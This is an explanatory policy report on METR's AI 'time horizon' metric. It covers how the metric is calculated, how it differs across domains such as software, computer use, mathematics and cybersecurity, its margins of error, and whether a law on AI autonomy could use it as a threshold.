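# One time horizon or several: how a law on AI autonomy could treat uneven capabilities

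## What is a time horizon, and why might a law use one?

A time horizon measures what an AI system can do, in units of human working time. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the system completes with a stated probability. That probability is usually 50%, and all time horizons below use 50% unless stated otherwise. A system with a two-hour time horizon has roughly an even chance of finishing a task that takes a competent professional two hours. It does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

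The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the leading AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed it to compare models of very different ability. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a percentage score, is informative only while systems get some of the problems right and some wrong, so nobody could put a language model from 2019 and one from 2025 on the same scale. The paper's scale is the time people take to complete tasks. On that scale, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, scored two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, scored 110 minutes.

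A law on AI autonomy would limit how much work an AI system may do without a person directing or checking it, or would put duties on the people who build and run systems that can do a lot of such work. Any such law must define which systems it covers. A time horizon is one attractive option, but its usefulness depends largely on how METR calculates it.

### How METR computes it

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI gets. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They measured a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts only (for two attempts, the square root of the product), which keeps one slow worker from dominating the figure. If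 two people finished a task in two hours and eight hours, for example, the geometric mean would be four hours, while the ordinary average would be five. For 21 tasks that lacked human timings, the researchers used their own estimates.

Next the AI system tries the same tasks inside a scaffold, the software that gives a language model its tools and manages its steps. In the 2025 paper, each system made about eight runs per task. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the current number as six. The researchers count each run as a success or a failure. If a task yields a graded score, they set the pass mark at human performance.

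Success rates fall as tasks get longer for humans, and the last step is to draw a curve through the fall. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to success against the logarithm of human time:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the time horizon and b the slope, which fixes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the two logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and p is one half. (Kwa and colleagues write the formula without naming a base for the logarithm; base 2 makes each doubling of task length one step, and a change of base only rescales b.)

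This example uses h = 320 minutes, METR's January 2026 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and an invented slope of 0.6. A 64-minute task is a fifth as long as the horizon. The base-2 logarithm of 5 is 2.32, and multiplying it by 0.6 gives 1.39, which makes p about 0.80. For a 1,280-minute task, four times as long as the horizon, the same calculation gives about 0.23. So a system with a horizon of five hours and twenty minutes would fail about a fifth of tasks that take a person about an hour, and would still finish nearly a quarter of tasks that take a person a little over 21 hours.

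The 80% horizon in this example is 64 minutes, which is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the slope were 1.2, the 80% horizon would be about 144 minutes and the 50% horizon would be unchanged. Two systems can therefore have the same 50% horizon but differ a good deal in how far people can rely on them for ordinary work, and a law that used only h and not b would treat them alike.

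A success rate p of 50% largely reflects which tasks a system can do at all, rather than an even chance of success on each task. In METR's data, GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes at the time, made repeated attempts at tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

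The scale of human time is also less even than the formula assumes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A legislator who raises a limit tenfold permits a larger increase in capability at some points on the scale than at others.

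### What the tasks are, and whose time counts

The original suite had 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks ranging from one minute to 30 hours. Seven were eight-hour machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark, and 66 were single steps that take a few seconds. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four file names is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to infer the rules for converting data from one format to another from examples, and write a program that applies them. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast. In January 2026, METR released an enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, still drawn mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

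In the podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Filan asked Rein, who co-wrote the paper, why the tasks come from these fields. Rein gave several reasons. The dangers that most worry METR involve software, hacking and AI research, so skill in those fields bears directly on risk. AI developers also concentrate on them. And a program can check the answers, which it can't easily do for a short story. Rein conceded that the choice may overstate what AI can do elsewhere. These are sensible reasons for a research group with particular worries, but the suite isn't a sample of human work in general, and METR doesn't claim it is.

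In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark tells us almost nothing of substance, because the tasks are contrived and the human timings come from a small and biased sample of people. This seems too harsh, since the scale does separate systems that everyone agrees are far apart. But METR's own figures support the complaint about the human sample. When Kwa and colleagues tried out tasks from METR's internal code, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. A repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could thus count as a task of between an hour and 40 minutes and six hours. The AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. A statute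 would have to define whose time counts, because "skilled human working time" could mean either the maintainer's or the contractor's.

### The latest figures and their margins

The newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update dated November 20, 2026. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can manage tasks that take a human about one working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is third-hand and has no uncertainty interval. The models did worse on the update's tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*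 (2026).

A measured time horizon can have a wide margin of error. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from five hours to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The interval is wide because the test suite has too few tasks hard enough to show where the system starts to fail. Time Horizon 1.1 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those; the other lengths were estimates. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

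Revising the task suite also changes the estimate. GPT-5's time horizon was 138 minutes on the original tasks and 214 minutes on the enlarged set, although the model had not changed. If a law had set a hypothetical limit of three hours, GPT-5 would have crossed it because METR replaced some tasks and added others. The interval around the later estimate, 117 to 480 minutes, also includes that limit.

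Thomas Kwa, the 2025 paper's lead author, acknowledges these limitations in a note that METR published in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was then four hours and 49 minutes, but he writes that he has no idea whether the true value is three and a half hours or six and a half. He stands by the trend, a doubling every six or seven months over the long run. The trend is more reliable because the errors affect all the systems together. A test suite that is too easy, for example, raises every horizon and leaves the rate of growth about the same. This is a problem for lawmakers because a legal limit depends on the level of a particular system on a particular day, and METR has less confidence in that measurement.

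### Human labour replaced

A time horizon of eight hours refers to eight hours of human labour. Kwa's note describes the horizon as the amount of serial human work that an AI system can replace with a 50% chance of success. The system's own working time is usually shorter, since METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The misreading that could do most harm in a statute is that an eight-hour horizon means the system can run unsupervised for eight hours.

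A system's time horizon can be longer or shorter than the time it spends running. Suppose, for illustration, that a system works five times as fast as a person. It would finish an eight-hour task in about an hour and a half, so a rule against running unsupervised for more than eight hours would still allow it to do five such tasks in a row. Another system could spend a week on a thousand unrelated one-hour mathematics problems without showing a long horizon. METR counts that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide the problems among themselves. METR thinks of a long task as one in which each step depends on the last, such as debugging a complex system where every repair exposes a new fault.

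A time horizon describes what a system is able to do, and it stays the same however long the system runs. A cap on unsupervised running time instead limits how people use the system, and an operator can comply with it by setting a timer. A legislature might well want such a cap too, for instance so that a person checks on the system every few hours.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a chart based on a 50% success rate does not address reliability at all. Kwa agrees at least that a time horizon of a given length does not mean every shorter task can be handed to an AI system, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The objection has less force for a law about danger, because someone who uses an AI system to break into computers may be content with one success in several tries. Four independent tries at even odds would give a 94% chance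 of at least one success, though the chance is lower in practice because METR's successes cluster on particular tasks. Horizons for higher success rates are also hard to measure. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% one, so it is only partly a separate measurement, and Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length.

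### Why a regulator might want the number anyway

Even with margins like these, a law might use a time horizon, mainly because it measures what a system can do. Some existing laws instead use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as their trigger, but compute no longer tracks capability as closely as it did. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes large gains during 2025 on hard tests in mathematics and science, and attributes them mostly to new training methods rather than larger training runs. A regulator who tracked only compute would have missed much of this progress.

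A time horizon is also easy to understand because it is measured in working hours. Few legislators know what a score of 25% on a mathematics benchmark means, but everyone knows roughly what a colleague can do in an afternoon or a week. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR set out in 2023 to give the public and policymakers credible outside tests of the pace of progress, and a measure in working hours suits that purpose.

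A time horizon is also more closely linked to autonomy than most test scores are. Rein told Filan that the measure tries to factor out how much expertise a task needs and capture something like the number of actions it takes. Filan had pointed out that people who can solve a simple differential equation may need no more time for it than others need to multiply two two-digit numbers, though the equation is harder in an obvious sense. Rein's reply in effect accepts this limitation. It is probably acceptable for a law on autonomy too, because such a law is concerned with systems that can complete a long chain of steps on their own. But a short horizon does not prove that a system is harmless, since dangerous advice that an expert could write down in ten minutes counts as a ten-minute task on this scale.

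No known law uses a time horizon, though a pending bill or a piece of agency guidance could contain one that has gone unnoticed. Time horizons have come closest to official use as evidence. In presenting an update to the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl cite the growth of the 50% horizon from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, but they attach no legal consequence to it. Developers voluntarily publish some related figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents have an estimated success rate of 46% on internal research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and 35% on those that take four to eight. The company also argues that the law should require AI laboratories to report indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own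 development. A duty to publish such figures would be much milder than a limit that depends on them.

A legislature that did want the limit would have to say which time horizon it meant, because a system has one for each kind of work it is tested on. Kwa estimates that the horizon for operating programs through the screen is 40 to 100 times shorter than the one for software. The law could use one headline number for the whole system, taken from a single domain (a kind of work with its own set of test tasks) or averaged over several. It could adopt a maximum rule, under which the longest horizon in any tested domain decides the system's legal status. Or it could set a separate threshold for each domain, so that a long horizon in cybersecurity, for example, would trigger duties concerning cybersecurity without affecting the system's other uses.

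## How much do time horizons differ between kinds of work?

In 2025 the leading AI systems had time horizons 40 to 100 times longer in software, mathematics contests and science questions than in operating websites and desktop programs. That estimate comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), which is still the main source for comparing domains. Many of the figures it uses for how long tasks take humans were estimated rather than measured.

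### How METR compared the domains

For the main comparison, METR used nine existing benchmarks and ran no new experiments. It chose benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and for which many leading systems had public scores. They include GPQA Diamond, which has hard multiple-choice science questions; MATH and a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest; and LiveCodeBench, which has competitive programming problems. In WebArena a system carries out tasks on websites, and in OSWorld it operates ordinary desktop programs through the screen. METR compared the results with those from its own suite of software tasks and added road data on Tesla's self-driving software.

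The curve is the one METR uses for software, with an allowance for guessing. A system that picks at random among four answers is right a quarter of the time, so its success rate levels off at c, the chance of a lucky guess, and never falls to zero. The usual way to write this is:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

For a question with four options, c is 0.25. METR set c at 0.001 for the AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and at zero for free-response questions. On this form of the curve, a system succeeds 62.5% of the time on a four-option question exactly as long as its time horizon, halfway between the 25% expected from guessing and 100%.

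To fit both the time horizon h and the slope b, METR needed to know how success changes with task length. It could estimate both for benchmarks with separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks. Other benchmarks have only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both values. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, about the average on its software suite, and searched for the time horizon at which the curve's predicted average score matched the real one.

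METR tested this shortcut on its own suite, where it could compare its estimates with those from the full method. The two methods' estimates were always within a factor of two of each other and usually within 25%. The shortcut did worse on LiveCodeBench, where the real slope is much steeper than 0.6, and gave OpenAI's o4-mini a far longer time horizon than the detailed data supported.

The human times vary even more in quality. For WebArena, METR took them from public records of people doing the tasks. For OSWorld, it divided the lengths of demonstrations by 0.7236, because that was the share of tasks people had completed. For GPQA, it averaged two experts' time annotations for each question. For MATH, Kwa timed himself on a few problems at each level of difficulty and got 24 of 28 right. For LiveCodeBench, he used roughly how long similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for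 job interviews: eight minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one.

METR's estimates for the AIME needed the most guesswork. Contestants have 180 minutes for 15 questions, and METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. If each question takes longer than the one before by the same ratio, the last one takes about 24 minutes. METR then divided each time by the chance that a strong contestant gets the question right. It put that chance at 10% for the last question, which therefore counts as a task of about four hours. The reasoning is that contestants trying the question one after another would spend about that long in total before somebody solved it.

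METR made no such correction for its own software tasks, because many of the people who failed them did so for reasons that don't apply to an AI system, such as not trying very hard. METR acknowledges that this may make software horizons look short compared with the others. A law that compared a system's mathematics and software horizons would therefore be comparing figures based on different definitions of human time.

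### The results in 2025

Time horizons were similar for software, mathematics contests and science questions. On METR's own suite, LiveCodeBench, MATH, the mock AIME and GPQA, the best systems had time horizons of between 50 and 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. METR's software figure was in the middle of the group, at about 100 minutes and doubling roughly every four months. The growth on METR's well-known chart was evidently not peculiar to the tasks METR had chosen. But all these benchmarks consist of self-contained problems whose answers a program can check, so their agreement is only weak evidence about other kinds of work.

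The time horizons on WebArena and OSWorld were 40 to 100 times shorter, which works out to between 1 and 2.5 minutes when compared with a horizon of 100 minutes. They were growing at about the same rate as the others, and METR puts them about two years behind. That lag is consistent with the ratios, since a system whose time horizon doubles every four months needs about 23 months to make up a factor of 50.

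METR doesn't know why the gap is so large. Inaccurate mouse clicks may be one reason. The OSWorld paper found them in more than 75% of the 550 failed attempts it examined, often after the system had planned the right steps. But they can't easily explain the gap on WebArena, where systems can read a page's underlying structure as text. The cause matters to a regulator because a developer might fix inaccurate clicking in one update, and a system's short horizon could then become much longer within days.

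The estimate for visual computer use is also among the least reliable in the study, because OSWorld was the only benchmark of its kind and METR had no task-by-task results for it. And the ratio of 50 does not directly measure the gap in ability. Most of the difference in time horizon between the two groups of benchmarks falls between two and 30 minutes, a range in which Fithian found that software tasks barely get harder as they get longer. If the same is true of visual computer use, which nobody has shown, the gap in ability is smaller than the ratio suggests.

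Driving improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. METR counted an hour's driving without a disengagement, when the human driver takes over, as success at an hour-long task. To estimate the length of drive with a 50% chance of success, METR multiplied the average time between disengagements by about 0.69 (ln 2), which assumes that they occur at a constant rate. The data came from surveys and tracking apps, and some drivers may have switched the software on only where they trusted it. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary figures. The result therefore describes only Tesla's product and may be a poor guide to the best that AI can do on the road.

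METR declined to give a time horizon for questions about videos, because longer videos were barely harder for the systems than shorter ones. It found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

The full spread across human work is probably wider than a factor of 100. METR expects time horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and it notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are barely represented in these benchmarks. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) reports Tamay Besiroglu's observation that an analysis based on chess would have given the systems of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days. Ho admits that the conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative. Still, a chess program is a clear example of a specialist system, with a long horizon in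 one domain and almost no ability in others.

### Software since then

The latest time horizon for software work with a known uncertainty interval is METR's 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the 12 hours literally, partly because the human completion times are more often guesses for the longest tasks.

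The guesses are numerous. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which reuses METR's task data, only 96 of the enlarged suite's 162 longer tasks have lengths that somebody measured. The other 66 have a researcher's estimate. (The suite also has 66 software actions that take under a minute.)

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that errors in human task times would tend to raise the 50% horizons of the most capable systems. One way of correcting for these errors lowers those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. For Claude Opus 4.6, that range would put the horizon between about five and 12 hours. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowers the same system's horizon by 40%. So even in software, which has by far the best data, a regulator could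 defend quite different horizons for one system.

### Computer use and browsing since then

Visual computer use has new scores but no known published time horizon. In May 2025, Ho reported a best OSWorld score of 42.5%, compared with about 73% for people, who took a median of 112 seconds per task. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark.

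When a system solves most of a benchmark's tasks and all the tasks are short, its estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on the assumed slope. Suppose, for simplicity, that every task takes a person two minutes. The score of 83.5% then gives a horizon of about 13 minutes with METR's assumed slope of 0.6, five minutes with a slope of 1.2, and 85 minutes with a slope of 0.3. These figures are illustrations, not measurements.

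*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab and its collaborators, presents a harder test. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the system has to read the company's rules, collect receipts from email and a bank account, and adjust the claim when a new message arrives halfway through. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks, the best result of any system tested, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13%.

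The same rough conversion, treating every task as 1.6 hours long, gives Claude Opus 4.8 a horizon of about 20 minutes at a slope of 0.6. That is fairly close to the 13 minutes from the older benchmark. It is also consistent with METR's 2025 estimate, since a horizon of two minutes in March 2025 that doubled every four to seven months would reach between nine and 27 minutes by June 2026. If the true figure is near 13 or 20 minutes, the 12-hour software horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the same series, is some 35 to 55 times longer, and the gap would have persisted while both horizons grew. However, the agreement depends on the assumed slope. At a slope of 0.3, the newer benchmark would imply a horizon of only four minutes.

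The July 2025 estimate of a minute or two for web browsing may well be out of date. OSWORLD 2.0 includes 31 imitation websites, including email and banking services, but it mixes them with desktop programs, so its overall score doesn't measure browsing alone.

### Mathematics and science since then

The 2025 time horizons for mathematics were measured on contest problems, and AI systems have since moved on to research. *AI #196*, a November 2026 newsletter by Zvi, gives a second-hand account of an extraordinary claim, that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic has reportedly cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

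Even if the account is right, it can't be used to calculate a time horizon. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes the people who succeed at it, and nobody had succeeded at this one. A regulator could say the system's horizon in mathematics was very long, but couldn't put a number of hours on it.

Mathematics may also be a poor guide to the pace of progress in other fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It points out that developers have deliberately targeted these fields, and that answers in them are easy to check automatically, which helps in training.

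METR's 2025 results include a time horizon for GPQA, a set of difficult questions about biology, physics and chemistry. METR didn't measure one for scientific work as a whole, which also involves deciding what to investigate, designing and running experiments, and making sense of messy results, often over months. A system could answer nearly every GPQA question and still be unable to run a laboratory project for a day.

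The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports separately that AI systems now outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and that they help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. The second finding is important for safety, but it concerns people working with an AI system's help, while a time horizon describes what the system completes without help.

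The closest thing to a time horizon for scientific work comes from AI research. OpenAI's estimated 46% success rate on internal tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly that length or a little less, though this covers only one company's work in one science. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal data at OpenAI and Google that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of research task that AI can handle in practice. The OpenAI figure is indeed well below METR's 12 hours, but the two sets of tasks are too different to show how much of the gap is due to benchmarks being tidier than real work.

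Robotics has benchmark scores but no measured time horizons. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that general-purpose models matched or beat purpose-built robot software on many benchmarks within weeks of the release of GPT-6 Astra. Test conditions varied widely, including the limit on the number of actions, so the results are hard to compare even with each other.

### Estimates that pool several domains

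Two projects from 2026 estimate time horizons over many benchmarks at once, but neither fills the gaps above. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates that the leading systems have time horizons of about two hours at 50% success and 40 minutes at 80%, with the 80% figure ranging from 40 minutes to 1.1 hours depending on the benchmark. This spread looks much narrower than METR's, possibly because BRIDGE predicts how long a task takes people from how well AI models do on it. If AI systems are bad at a two-minute clicking task, this method will tend to overestimate how long the task takes people, which hides the weakness that a comparison between domains should reveal.

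*Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for systems that must answer without first writing out any reasoning. Under that restriction, GPT-5.5 has an even chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. A system's horizon can therefore change greatly with the test conditions, even within the same domain.

### The UK's cyber horizon

One government body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests leading models and estimates a time horizon for cybersecurity. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tasks in which a system must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained targets, for instance by working out what a program does without its source code. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

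AISI reports a system's time horizon as the length of task it completes 80% of the time. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write. Under these conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, which is nearly a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase in a year. That estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

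It's also unclear how far they exceeded the trend, because the test was almost too easy for them. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, while GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt and completed the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. It keeps the limit so that it can compare models, and accepts that the resulting figures understate what the models can do.

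AISI's 16 minutes can't be compared directly with a 50% horizon, which would be longer for the same system. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would convert to a 50% horizon of about 80 minutes if the slope were 0.6, or about 36 minutes if it were 1.2. Even after that conversion, AISI's figure would reflect a token limit and a simple scaffold, while METR gave its systems enough computing power on its software tasks that more would not have helped. A reader who compared 16 minutes in cybersecurity with several hours in software might conclude that the model was weak at hacking, when much of the difference came from how AISI and METR measure.

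The growth rates are easier to compare than the levels, because a fixed token limit or a stricter success rate affects successive models in roughly the same way. AISI calculates that METR's 80% software horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, which is close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months. But similar growth rates in two domains don't make their levels comparable.

The table gives the latest usable figure for each domain. The minutes for browsing and computer use come from dividing METR's 100-minute software horizon by 40 and by 100.

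| Domain | Value | Date | Reliability level | Source of the human times | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6); interval 5 to 66 hours | February 2026 | 50% | Measured for 96 of 162 longer tasks; researchers' estimates for the rest | Best available, but few long tasks |
| Mathematics contests | Within a range of about 50 to 200 minutes or more | July 2025 | 50% | Exam length and assumptions (AIME); one researcher's own times (MATH) | Weak and out of date |
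| Science questions | Within the same range | July 2025 | 50% | Two expert annotations per question | Moderate; covers answering questions only |
| Scientific work | No time horizon | – | – | – | Scattered results; internal figures for AI research at OpenAI |
| Web browsing | About 1 to 2.5 minutes | July 2025 | 50% | Records of people doing the tasks | Weak; probably out of date |
| Visual computer use | About 1 to 2.5 minutes | July 2025 | 50% | Lengths of demonstrations, adjusted for human failures | Weak; one benchmark and an assumed slope |
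| Visual computer use, newer test | Score only: 20.6% of tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours | June 2026 | None | Estimated working times for skilled users | Good as a score; gives no time horizon |
| Driving (Tesla) | Growth only: 0.6 doublings a year | July 2025 | 50% | Distance at assumed speeds | Weak; volunteers' data on one product |
| Cybersecurity | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5); doubling every 4.7 months | Trend estimated February 2026 | 80% | Measured for just over a third of tasks; expert estimates for the rest | Good for the trend; newest models exceed the test |

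## Does a time horizon mean anything in every domain?

A time horizon is meaningful only in a domain where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. If a system does about as well on ten-hour tasks as on ten-minute ones, no task length marks the limit of what it can do. The logistic formula will still give a number of minutes, because it gives one for almost any set of scores. Before a law relies on a time horizon in a domain, someone has to check that longer tasks are harder for AI systems there. METR ran this check on several benchmarks in its July 2025 comparison of domains, and some failed.

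### How METR tests the condition

The check relies on the slope, b in the logistic formula. Each time a task's length doubles, the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) rise by a factor of exp(b). That factor is 1.82 at METR's usual software slope of 0.6, but only 1.28 at a slope of 0.25. If more than half of the AI systems tested on a benchmark had slopes below this 0.25 cut-off, METR considered human time too weak a guide to difficulty and left the benchmark out of its main results.

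Suppose a system completes half of all one-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, it would complete about 88% of six-minute tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.25, which just passes METR's test, the figures would be 70% and 30%, so making a task a hundred times longer would lower the success rate by only 40 percentage points. The cut-off is a judgment call, and a regulator could reasonably set a stricter one.

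METR's own software suite and the mock AIME passed, with similar slopes for weak and strong systems. LiveCodeBench, the competitive programming benchmark, had a much steeper slope. To match the slope of METR's suite, its hard problems would have to take people about 40 times as long as its easy ones, but METR estimated that they take five times as long. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways other than length. A steep slope therefore shows that human time predicts difficulty on a particular set of tasks, but length may not be what makes those tasks difficult.

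A later study of mathematics, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), is also fairly encouraging. It fits METR-style horizons to problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. When the researchers replaced the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time, the systems ranked in much the same order and had similar horizons. The paper nonetheless treats these horizons as summaries of one benchmark, dependent on whose solving times are used and which problems are included.

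### Videos, freelance jobs and science questions

Video-MME is a benchmark of questions about videos of different lengths. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes long and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If we take one minute and 45 minutes as typical lengths for the two groups and ignore lucky guesses, those scores imply a slope of about 0.14. METR calculated that the success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, but this doesn't mean that the model could do 16 hours of human work.

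METR explains that answering questions about a longer video doesn't require more steps. A question about three moments in a lecture takes roughly the same reasoning whether the lecture lasts ten minutes or an hour. Longer software tasks do require more steps, and each one is another chance to fail.

The long videos may have been padded with irrelevant footage, so METR also tested whether the length of the relevant footage affected success. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on all 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer the question. The relevant length had little or no effect. Each doubling lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3.

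Neither result quite tests the condition, because video length isn't human working time. A person can skip ahead and answer in much less time than the video lasts. METR couldn't find measured human times for these questions and acknowledges that such times might predict difficulty better. The results do show the danger of using a cheap substitute for human time, which an agency with a small budget would be tempted to do.

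Another possible substitute is price, which ought to reflect the hours a job takes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs listed with the prices clients offered, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with price. This surprised METR, because the skills involved seem close to those in its own suite. Six months later, Kwa wrote in his note on limitations for METR (2026) that he still didn't know the reason. This is awkward for a regulator because software is the domain where time horizons otherwise work best.

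GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, comes with experts' estimates of how long each question takes people, but the link between that time and difficulty for models still breaks down as models improve. The link looked strong for GPT-4 Turbo and weak for the much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once a model answers most of the questions correctly, its remaining errors no longer fall mainly on the ones that take people longest. METR treats the pattern as noisy because the sample is small and the questions don't vary much in length. But if the pattern is real, the time horizon becomes unusable for the most capable systems, which matter most for a law on autonomy.

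### How a flat slope inflates the horizon

When the slope is nearly flat, a modest success rate can produce a very long time horizon. Suppose the typical task in a domain takes an hour and a system succeeds at 60% of such tasks. If h is the 50% horizon, t is the typical task length and b is the slope, then h is log2(h/t) = ln(0.6/0.4)/b ≈ 0.405/b doublings longer than t. With a slope of 0.6, that is about two-thirds of a doubling, which gives a horizon of about 1.6 hours. A slope of 0.1 gives about four doublings, or 17 hours. A slope of 0.05 gives about eight doublings, or 275 hours, which is more than 11 days of continuous work.

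A shallow slope exaggerates small improvements just as much. If the success rate rose from 60% to 65%, the horizon would grow about 1.3-fold with a slope of 0.6, but more than fourfold with a slope of 0.1.

Slopes this flat occur in real data. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI answers to text-based work tasks from across the American economy. They drew the tasks from a US Department of Labor list of what workers in each occupation do, and had 41 language models attempt them. People with experience of the work rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept it without edits. About 60% of the answers scored 7 or more.

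Success hardly depended on how long the task takes a person. A tenfold increase in length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. The fitted slope was 0.27 per tenfold increase, or about 0.08 per doubling, a third of METR's cut-off. (Researchers quote slopes per doubling, per tenfold increase and in natural logarithms, so any legal cut-off would have to state its unit.)

The slope also varied between kinds of job. Longer tasks were significantly harder in half of the 22 job families, including management and computing. In the rest, including legal work and healthcare, the slope was not distinguishable from zero. The steepest slope, for personal care and service, was only about 0.12 per doubling.

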